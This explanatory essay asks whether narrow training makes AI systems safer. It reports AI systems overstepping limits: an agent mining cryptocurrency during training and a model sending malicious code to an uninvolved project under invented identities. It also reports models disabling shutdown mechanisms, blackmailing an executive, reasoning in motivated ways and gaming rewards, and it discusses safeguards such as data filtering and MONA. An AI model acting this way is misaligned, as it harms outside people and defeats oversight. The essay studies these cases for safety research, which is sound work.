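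Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions accompanied by a user's hint. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and the researchers tracked how much changing one wrong hint to another swayed the model. The equation's estimates closely followed the measured changes. Because the equation is an identity, the experiment tested whether its terms can be estimated from samples. Developers can't use it to predict which traits will be correlated with reward, but it does imply that a trait absent from every output cannot spread by selection. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce another formal framework and measure the training pressures that make some traits more common during RL.

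*Physics of RL* goes further, with a mathematical toy model of when reward-seeking should win. Suppose a model reasons about the grader on a fraction *p* of its attempts and otherwise relies on habits specific to the task. If the average rewards of the two approaches are *a* and *b*, selection changes *p* at a rate roughly proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*).

Even a useful approach spreads slowly while it is rare. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, its share grows about 25 times faster at *p* = 0.5 than at *p* = 0.01. At *p* = 0.01, the specific habits get 99 percent of the practice, so they may become as good as reasoning about the grader before it spreads. On a single task, reward-seeking therefore becomes dominant only if it starts with a large enough advantage or improves much faster with practice.

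Training on more tasks favours reasoning about the grader over task-specific habits if that reasoning transfers between tasks. Suppose there is enough computing power for 10,000 practice attempts. A habit specific to one task can benefit from all 10,000 if that is the only task, but from only 100 if there are 100 equally common tasks. If half the value of practice in reasoning about the grader carries over from each task to every other, that reasoning gets the equivalent of 100 + 99 × 50, or 5,050, attempts on every task. This is the intuition behind the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

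The conclusion holds only if reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as task-specific skills. The model also assumes that getting better at the task doesn't help an attempt that includes reasoning about the grader, which its author considers unrealistic. One reader objected that arithmetic also transfers well and isn't reward-seeking. This seems right, so varied training should favour honest general skills as much as dishonest ones. The model predicts how broad the skills learned through RL will be, but only the rewards determine whether they are good or bad.

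Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, give an encouraging example of good behaviour spreading. They used RL to reward traits like truthfulness in realistic situations from fields such as health, science and education. The model improved on dozens of tests of good behaviour, including tests outside its training domains. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motives that RL could favour about equally, and that inoculation prompting can make better motives nearly as competitive.

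The theory is mildly reassuring about narrow training. A program trained from scratch on deliveries has one grader and one kind of task, so general reasoning about graders has no advantage over learning which streets are slow. Varied training is the usual remedy for goal misgeneralization, since an agent that sees coins in many places can't succeed by always running to the right. But varied training may also encourage reward-seeking, and adding more variety won't expose this if the model correctly works out what every grader rewards.

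The reassurance is weaker for a language model, because its earlier training was varied. A narrow final stage limits what the model has to learn, but it does little to limit the behaviours it can already produce. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* emphasizes that strategies already common when RL begins tend to become more common. If broad RL has taught a model to reason about graders on a tenth of its attempts, later RL on deliveries starts from that rate. Emergent misalignment also depends on the starting point, since narrow data could change the model broadly only because pretraining had made a broad trait easy to reach.

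### A strategy or a changed disposition?

A cross-domain strategy has to help the system reach a goal. Saying that AI should enslave people doesn't help a model write insecure code, so most emergent misalignment is a change in how the model tends to behave rather than a better way to do its task. Such a change can still make cross-domain strategies more likely. For example, a model may know how to get vans from the next depot but leave them alone because taking them would be overstepping. Training that weakens this restraint would make the model more likely to take the vans, even if it learned nothing new about how to get them.

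Anthropic's sabotage result is closer to a strategy, because a model that cheats would benefit from a broken detector. But the same model also helped imaginary hackers, which gained it nothing, so a general willingness to do harm explains more of the results. Changing a score field is clearly a means to reward, but the field was present in training, so selection could have favoured changing it directly, just as it favoured an evolved program that deleted answer files.

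The o3 results are the best evidence of a strategy, because whether the model broke its promise depended on how useful it believed that would be. A disposition to break promises would have appeared whichever documents the model had read. However, the strategy appeared only with a promise made during a programming task, and the model was trained on many tasks rather than one.

The parcel company could use this method on its language model. One copy would read documents saying that the council reopens roads when residents complain, and another would read documents saying that it ignores them. Both would then get an email account and plan deliveries around the closed ring road. If only the first copy wrote complaints, it would be using them to get parcels delivered on time. If both wrote them equally often, or both also became rude to customers, the delivery training had probably changed the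 model's disposition instead. The company should run the same comparison on the model from before that training, because the training could explain a gap between the copies only if the gap had grown since then.

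## Do general agents given a narrow task reach for outside resources?

An agent built on a language model could find an outside strategy by planning with what it already knows about computers, money and people, without the lucky accidents that led Layzell's circuits to the radio. Some agents do find such strategies. In one set of simulated tests from 2026, models tried to attack strangers' software in zero to 60 percent of runs, depending on the model, although nobody had asked them to. The reason is harder to establish. The last stage of training may have taught an agent to finish tasks by any means, pretraining may have supplied the idea, or the wording of the task may have left no other way to succeed.

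### Cryptocurrency mining during training

ROME is a coding agent from a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. According to the team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), the developers started with a general Qwen3 model and trained it on about 800 billion more tokens of code, reasoning problems, general text and recorded agent behaviour. They then fine-tuned it on about a million examples. The only narrow stage was the RL that followed, which used roughly 2,000 tasks with automatically checked results.

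During RL training, an agent used its team's processors to mine cryptocurrency and in one case opened a connection to an outside address that could have let someone bypass the firewall. The agent had not been prompted to do any of this, and its tasks didn't require it. The team began investigating after Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. They first suspected a configuration error or an outside break-in, but the violations recurred across several training runs. When they compared the firewall's timestamps with their RL records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team also found in the logs that the agent had started these actions itself.

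The matching records are good evidence that the agent caused the traffic. However, the team doesn't report how many such episodes there were, what the agent's reasoning was, or whether these episodes earned more reward than others. The team calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of RL, but it's hard to see how mined coins would help an agent pass a programming test, since it would have to spend them on something useful before the test ended. If mining had raised the reward, RL should have made it steadily more common, but the team saw no clear pattern over time.

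The agent may instead have reproduced something from its training data. The team drew on about a million public code repositories and on terminal sessions from developer forums, which probably include mining software and network scans. The team could check by running saved copies of the model from before and after RL on the same tasks, in a sealed environment with a fake network. If the copy from before RL also mined, the behaviour came from earlier training. If only the later copy did, the rewards for episodes with mining would show whether RL had favoured mining directly. The team could also rewrite the tasks that preceded the violations to test whether something in them had suggested network access without asking for it.

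### Shutdown and invented workplaces

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025) introduces InstrumentalEval, a set of scenarios that test for instrumental behaviour, such as a model trying to copy itself when given another goal. In one case, a model given the task of making money replicated itself. The researchers expected more of this behaviour from models trained directly by RL, such as OpenAI's o1, than from models trained mainly on human preferences. But models from different families also differ in ability and pretraining, so a gap between them wouldn't show that RL caused it. A fairer comparison would take one pretrained model and apply each kind of later training to a separate copy.

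In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models simple problems to solve on a computer that was due to shut down before they had finished. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism despite instructions not to interfere with it. The highest rate in any condition was 97 percent of runs.

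The rate of shutdown resistance depended heavily on how clearly the prompt stated the shutdown instruction and where the instruction appeared. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that Gemini 2.5 Pro faced two conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting. This explains the model's behaviour well and makes a general drive for self-preservation less likely. It is less reassuring about instrumental strategies, because a model that disables a shutdown mechanism just to finish its problems is doing what Omohundro predicted his chess robot would do.

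Artificial set-ups are a more serious problem for *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), in which models managed the email of an invented company and learned that an executive planned to replace them. Many threatened to reveal the executive's affair. The researchers deliberately closed off milder options, so the rates can't be applied to real offices. Claude Opus 4 made the threat in 55.1 percent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of runs where it wrote that it was a test. Tests like this may therefore underestimate misbehaviour as well as exaggerate it.

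### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise that affected real people. Each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the models' full ability. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the instructions did not specifically rule out using the internet or deceiving people.

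UK AISI found no unsanctioned action against anyone outside the exercise in 112 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such action in nine of 43 runs of the company's model Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such action in one of 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs combined.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a news report, summarizes Anthropic's account of the worst run. After trying permitted methods without success, Mythos 5 found that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and concluded that malicious code in the right project might reach that machine. It submitted such code to a project whose developers had nothing to do with the exercise and posed as a human in emails to them. After an outside developer warned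 that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 invented another person to vouch for it. The project's developers never accepted the code, and the run ended when the model ran out of tokens.

UK AISI's security team discovered the attack because its general monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

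This is a much clearer case of planning than ROME's mining. Each step served the goal of getting into the test network, and the model had to reason about a machine, a website and several people to connect the steps. Still, attacks through shared software are a standard topic in computer security and must have appeared in the model's training data. The model applied this familiar idea to people outside the exercise.

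The wording of the task contributed to the unsanctioned behaviour. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the route the designers intended, leaving the model no permitted way to succeed. In seven of the ten Mythos 5 runs with this mistake, the model tried the prohibited route anyway, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But UK AISI also saw unsanctioned behaviour in runs with correct instructions, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

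### Replaying the attack

Anthropic and UK AISI both replayed the worst run with simulated responses in place of the internet. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of Anthropic's replays that started early in the run. When the researchers edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people, the rate fell to 13 percent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2 percent of replays, or 5 percent when the edited transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of momentum had built up.

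UK AISI's researchers found similar persistence. Agents on long tasks regularly summarize their own work to save space. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and then added up to 16 statements indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. With about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm someone and was out of scope. Yet even with all 16, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

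The direct prohibition stopped most attacks, while the facts about the victim stopped none. If the parcel company gives its delivery agent an email account, it should therefore list the people the agent must not contact, rather than rely on the agent to infer this from who they are. It should also add another safeguard, because the written rule still failed 3 times in 25.

Mythos 5 could evidently judge the attack correctly but didn't apply that judgment while it was working, much as Gick and Holyoak's students knew the fortress story but didn't use it. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often continued attacks despite answering, when asked, that the attacks would harm a real person. This gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos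 5.

The model's explanations were also one-sided. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument about whether the maintainer was real, and the models used only ones that favoured a simulated maintainer. For example, in 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence of simulation a project file with instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files too. Less capable Anthropic models made these bad arguments less often, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task.

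If they are right, the attack was partly a plan and partly a habit carried over from training. But their evidence about the cause is indirect, and a model's stated reasoning may not be what drives its actions. Anthropic could test the suspicion by taking copies of Mythos 5 saved before and after its RL and starting each one at the point where the attack was almost ready, since an earlier copy might be too weak to get that far by itself. If only the later copies went ahead, RL would be the likely cause. If all of them did, the cause would have to be earlier training or the situation itself. Running each copy with both the correct and the faulty instructions would show how much the wording contributes.

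### How often do other models do this?

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a named target in scope, and recorded how often models tried to deliver malicious code to someone else. In the table, models whose names begin with "Mythos" or "Opus" are Anthropic's, and the others are OpenAI's.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
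|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

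Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work, so GPT-5.5 might behave worse where attacking is easier. Delivery was the last of several stages. Opus 4.8 created a false identity in 27 percent of runs, and most of its runs ended early because it had filled its context window.

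These rates describe agents that were already struggling, since every exercise began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Running the same exercises without that summary would show how much it affects the rates. The result for GPT-6 Astra is especially hard to interpret because in 89 percent of runs it stated that its tools' responses were fabricated. They were, but the attacks were still outside its instructions.

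The newer Anthropic models appear to behave much better than Mythos 5. In Anthropic's replays, they also began the attack in only 0 to 13 percent of cases. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while UK AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognized a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of the simulated exercises, and the newer models did so much more often.

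UK AISI's caution seems justified. When its researchers placed Mythos 5.1 in the middle of the original attack, it often continued, although it almost never started one in the 100 exercises. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for the newer Mythos 5.2, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Researchers could find out by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested and repeating the exercises. If the attacks returned, the low rates would be due more to the model recognizing tests than to better training.

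Serious cases seem rare across a developer's full records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained access to real systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million showed signs of internet access, and found no others as severe. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four, so the count could be too low.

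In all four cases, the instructions said the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had connected it to the internet. The instructions therefore explain more of the models' behavior than they do in UK AISI's exercise, where the models had internet access by design. Repeating the four exercises with accurate instructions would show whether the models would still attack.

Rates are also low in tests of more ordinary work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four leading models working as coding assistants. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's own tests, reports that the failure rate on a test of destructive actions fell from 25.0 percent for Opus 4.5 to 8.2 percent for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 percent for Mythos Preview.

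Even so, Anthropic warned in its risk report on Mythos Preview that the model sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles to finishing a task. Mythos 5 likewise attacked the software project only after its permitted methods had failed. A delivery agent's good record on ordinary mornings would therefore be poor evidence of what it would do when the ring road is closed, the next depot has refused to lend its vans and it must still meet a punctuality target.

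## Does specialization make an AI system safer?

The parcel company could try to make its delivery agent safer by making it narrower. It could reward only punctuality, keep certain subjects out of the training data, remove unwanted skills after training, limit what the agent can see and do, or train it to consider only the near future. These methods interfere with different ways the agent could find a strategy outside its training domain.

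| Way of narrowing | Selection (trial and error) | Generalization (carried-over habits) | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow reward | Open | Open if earlier training was broad | Open if earlier training was broad |
| Filtered training data | Open | Harder if the habit came from the removed data | Harder until someone supplies the missing facts |
| Removing skills after training | Open | Harder until further training restores the skill | Harder until further training restores the skill |
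| Limited observations and actions | Closed for anything the system can't affect | Closed for anything the system can't affect | Open if people carry out its suggestions |
| Short horizon in training | Closed only for tricks that pay off later | Open | Open, but training no longer rewards long plans |

A narrow reward does the least. Layzell rewarded his circuits for little more than a steady signal, and some of them became radios.

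### Filtering the training data

Developers can delete documents about a subject before training so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training.

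The filtered models kept their general knowledge, but did no better than chance on questions about the removed biology when they couldn't compare the possible answers. The researchers then tried to teach the biology back by fine-tuning the models on relevant text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, over ten times more than models in which the researchers had suppressed the knowledge after training.

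Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text also quickly undid the later suppression, but it didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. This matters even to a company that isn't worried about attackers, because its own routine training could bring back a skill it thought it had removed.

Filtering can also remove single words and phrases. GPT-2 picked up some French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents, so deleting only documents that are mainly about a subject may not be enough to keep a model from learning it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical tokens from otherwise harmless documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was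 equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both methods worked better on larger models.

Suppressing the knowledge during training, in addition to filtering the data, makes it even harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of those documents. A one-billion-parameter model then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the model's pretraining data. These figures aren't comparable to the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which measured question answering rather than text prediction.

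In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single fine-tuning run to restore filtered knowledge, like those in *Deep Ignorance*, costs less than $100. The main cost may be data rather than computing time. O'Brien and colleagues suggested in 2025 that good data could become the main obstacle, since the biology documents and tests they used were part of a collection that cost over $200,000 to make.

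A more basic limit is that a model can use knowledge it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Similarly, a delivery model that had never read about councils could find out what they do from one web search.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Image models seem to fit this pattern. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a model trained on data filtered to remove unsafe images still produced them 16.6 percent of the time, and further training on exclusively safe images raised the rate to 25.3 percent. The filter may have missed some unsafe images, so this doesn't prove that the model assembled its unsafe images from harmless parts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight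 AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter.

Most of the parcel company's worries concern everyday knowledge. Few documents explain how to modify a virus, but stories about borrowing things, complaining to officials and getting round a rule are everywhere. An experiment by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, suggests how hard such knowledge is to remove. They removed all children's stories in the category "A Deadline or Time Limit" from a small model's training data. The model still predicted such stories as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 65 percent of its training, presumably because stories about deadlines share so much with other stories. The loss was far smaller than in the medical experiments, though those also used larger models.

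### Removing skills from a finished model

Developers could instead start with a capable general model and remove what the task doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues tested this on small networks that had learned two separate families of parity problems. They tried to keep one family and remove the other by pruning, which means deleting parts of a network. They deleted the neurons whose loss least harmed the skill they wanted to keep.

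The two skills were often entangled. Even after pruning the network as much as possible while preserving the wanted skill, a little extra training could often recover some of the unwanted skill. The amount recovered varied between networks that differed only in their random starting values.

A penalty during further training on the wanted skill helped. The training minimized

*L* + λ × Σ_*g* √(Σ_*i* θ_*i*²),

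where *L* is the error on the wanted skill, each group *g* contains the weights θ_*i* of one neuron, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron with weights 3 and 4 adds 5 to the sum, and one with all its weights at zero adds nothing. The penalty therefore pushes the network to do without whole neurons rather than to shrink every weight a little. In the network they illustrate, the researchers could then prune further, and they could no longer recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

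Michaud and colleagues also compared pruning with distillation, in which a small new network learns to imitate a large one. For recognizing handwritten even digits, pruning produced smaller networks from less data. Only aggressive pruning, starting from a network with two layers of 1,200 neurons, consistently reached 97 percent accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. For predicting Python code, pruning a billion-parameter language model also beat both distillation and training from scratch at a given model size and amount of data. That comparison leaves out the resources used to train the general model.

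The Python result is weak evidence about safety, because Michaud and colleagues did not test what else the pruned models could still do. They also found that deleting neurons at random worked about as well as choosing them carefully, once the model had trained a little more. If the model had a separate set of neurons for Python, choosing carefully should have worked better.

Unlearning methods keep the whole network but train it to do badly on the unwanted subject, and they tend to be fragile. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) applied a standard method, NPO, to a model with 7 billion parameters, after which its accuracy on four-option questions about hazardous biology was 26 percent, about chance. Fine-tuning on 60 samples brought accuracy back to 63 percent. With the paper's modified method, it rose only to 36 percent, a large improvement, though against a very small attack.

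Because skills are so entangled in finished models, some researchers try to keep them apart from the start. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved part of a network for biology. During training on Wikipedia, articles labelled as biology could change only that part, which the researchers then set to zero. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of training, compared with 13 million after a common unlearning method and 85 to 92 million after filtering the articles out of the training data. The method is therefore little or no more durable than filtering, but it works better when the classifier mislabels articles, because their effect tends to collect in the reserved part too. It needed about 6 percent more computing power to reach the same general ability.

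Roland and colleagues add a small removable module to a model for each sensitive subject, so one training run can produce versions for different users. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off gave nearly the same result as training a separate model on filtered data. A company could use this to give its delivery program knowledge of Python but not virology. It couldn't easily do the same with persuasion, because nobody has a labelled set of documents on it that could be removed without weakening the rest of the training data.

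### Training for the short term

Long strategies need training or planning to connect an action with a reward that comes much later. Google DeepMind researchers tried to cut that connection in a method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe in *MONA*. Ordinary RL credits an action with its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that follow:

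*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

MONA credits it only with

*r*_I + *r*_A,

where *r*_I is the immediate reward and *r*_A is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this judgment without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose the delivery program loses 1 point today by raising a false alarm, but the alarm frightens the depot manager into leaving a spare van, which earns the program 3 points tomorrow. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, ordinary RL credits the alarm with −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7 points and reinforces it. Under MONA, an overseer who sees no good reason for the alarm gives it no approval, so its credit is −1. If the program instead openly asks for a spare van, the overseer can approve the request.

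Farquhar and colleagues tried both methods in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary RL, it learned to write correct tests that were so easy that bad code could pass them. In the second, a model summarized loan applications and then decided on them from the summaries, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Nationality always predicted the right decision in the data, by design. With ordinary RL, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. In the third, a simple agent on a grid earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode was meant to end when a camera detected the box going in. With a long horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in.

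MONA prevented all three tricks. In the programming task, the agents trained with it got lower scores in training but wrote better code. The settings were small and designed to encourage cheating, and the researchers had told the programming model to write incorrect solutions at first so that RL would have something to improve. The comparison is still fair because both methods used the same rewards.

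The overseer's approval must not depend on results. When the researchers replaced that approval with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task, the loan model went back to encoding nationality. So the parcel company couldn't calculate *r*_A from the next day's punctuality figures. A person or another model would have to judge whether each action made sense.

MONA can keep an AI system from using good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think its benefits will outweigh this drawback only for much more capable ones.

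MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that need only one step, and for a language model, writing a whole misleading letter to the council could be a single step. It also doesn't remove the ability to make long plans that the model learned in pretraining. Training would no longer reward an attack like Mythos 5's for its eventual success, but the model would retain information about how such attacks work.

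### Tools that only give advice

The strictest way to limit an AI system's actions is to build only tools, the kind of system Bostrom warned about, and leave every action to people. Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of such "tool AI", used Google Maps as his example. It scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the user can accept it or ask for another. In his view, software like this has no reason to trick anyone, because it has no goal of getting the user to drive the route.

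More recent proposals apply the idea to very capable systems. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would form theories about the world and answer questions with probabilities, without goals of its own. It could help with research and estimate whether another AI agent's proposed action would cause harm. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He thinks developers could get most of the benefits from systems that lack at least one of the three.

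Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, objects in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool might recommend being made into an agent. Suppose a user asks it for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, which is clever and cheap to run. For almost any goal, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, or at least to follow its advice so closely that it becomes one in practice.

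One reader replied that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would have no reason to do this, just as Google Maps doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong answered that a tool that stops after suggesting a plan can still suggest one that makes it an agent. He is right, but the tool has to be able to express such a plan and include itself among the resources the plan uses. A program that can only assign parcels to vans can't do either, but a language model can do both, and might reasonably advise the company to let it send the emails itself.

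Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition will push people to replace tools with agents, whatever the tools recommend. If human approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. As programs improve, the person becomes the main source of delay and eventually of errors. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided the games.

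Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because the ability to act helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to study, run experiments and spend more computing time on hard cases. It can also decline to act, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. This last argument assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it compares only performance. As the Mythos 5 attack showed, an agent with more options has more ways to do harm, and a buyer who has to pay for the harm may prefer the slower tool.

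Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change. Aguirre would rely on such pressure, including legal liability and limits on computing power. Whether tools survive therefore depends partly on politics. Advice also has effects of its own. Gwern notes that drivers who follow Google Maps change the traffic it predicts. Keeping a person in charge of each action does little to prevent such effects if the person accepts every suggestion.

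### Can narrow systems compete?

General models currently lead in many fields where one might expect specialized models to do better. The strongest mathematical results of late 2026 came from general models such as Claude. Michaud and colleagues remark that the best models at mathematics and programming can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. The parity experiment suggests one reason is that some narrow skills are much easier to learn after learning simpler skills from outside the task.

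Some important models in biology are still trained only on data from their own field. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models only on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and these models can rank mutations by their likely effect. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the rank correlation between their predictions and laboratory measurements rose by 0.23 on non-viral proteins. This is evidence that a narrow model can be useful and improve with size. Maiwald and colleagues didn't compare their models with general language models, so it isn't evidence that a narrow model is better than a general one.

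Rathi and Radford offer a direct comparison on a simpler task, marking which words in a document are medical. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of medical words found with the share of marked words that are medical. A 65-million-parameter model they trained from scratch on educational web pages scored 0.834, while an existing general-purpose model six times its size scored 0.812. They attribute part of their models' success to specialized training data, but the evidence for that is weak. Educational web pages aren't very narrow data, and when the researchers made half the training text of a later model medical papers, its score on the same test fell slightly, from 0.880 to 0.877. Most of the improvement came from a different model design.

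A narrow system that competes well can still be dangerous. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the philosopher Susan Schneider's term "savant" for systems that are superhuman in a few applications and far below human ability elsewhere. A protein model cannot write to a council or open a bank account, but a malicious user could use it to help design a dangerous virus. When Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data, the correlation between the largest model's predictions and measurements on viral proteins fell by 0.124 on average, but about $80 of computing time was enough to restore the lost performance.

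Specialization therefore protects better against strategies a system finds outside its training domain than against misuse by its users. That mostly suits the parcel company. Routes improve in small steps, the company's records contain most of what a planner needs, and a program that outputs only routes would probably be enough. Such a program could never get the ring road reopened, but a dispatcher could write a letter requesting it.

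## What does the evidence mean for comprehensive AI services?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that advanced AI could consist of many separate systems that each do a job, rather than one agent that can do everything. He calls this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. A program that outputs only routes, working beside a dispatcher who writes the letters, is a small version of it. Drexler offers CAIS partly as a forecast, since companies were already selling translation and image recognition as services, and partly as advice, since he thinks it is the safer way to build powerful AI. The advice depends on services having little reason or opportunity to find strategies outside their domains.

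### What counts as a service

Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Rohin Shah (2019), an AI safety researcher who summarized Drexler's report, defines it more narrowly as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a translation program takes in a text and returns a translation. Its job would end there even if it knew more chemistry and history than any person.

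The collection is comprehensive because it includes services that develop new services. If a client needs something that no existing service does, some services work out what the client wants, and others design, train and test a system that does it. Drexler considers this ability to develop new abilities equivalent to general intelligence, and sees no need to put it inside a single system. AI research could accelerate as AI services automated more of its steps, without any program rewriting itself. A company could still order an agent for a particular task, but progress wouldn't depend on agents.

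Drexler also separates learning from competence. A scientist who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely make this separation, because each released version of a system can be fixed software. Experience from many copies goes back to a central developer, who trains and tests the next version. Rewards during use couldn't teach a fixed delivery program to rely on urgent marks, but the developer could still reinforce the habit by training the next version on records from days when the marks had worked.

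Shah objects that a trained network may keep learning or planning while in use, particularly if it has external memory. This objection has become stronger since 2019. Language models adapt to examples in their input, and agents keep notes on long tasks, so a model with fixed weights can still try something, see that it works and do it again.

### Optimization as a constraint

Bostrom worried that a powerful enough search would find plans that nobody wanted. Drexler argues that strong optimization can have the opposite effect. His argument has four premises:

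1. The task has a limited scope and a definite end.
2. Developers score the system on its results, and subtract something for the resources it uses and the unwanted effects it has.
3. Abilities and actions that don't help with the task use resources, so they lower the score.
4. The stronger the optimization, the more thoroughly it removes whatever lowers the score.

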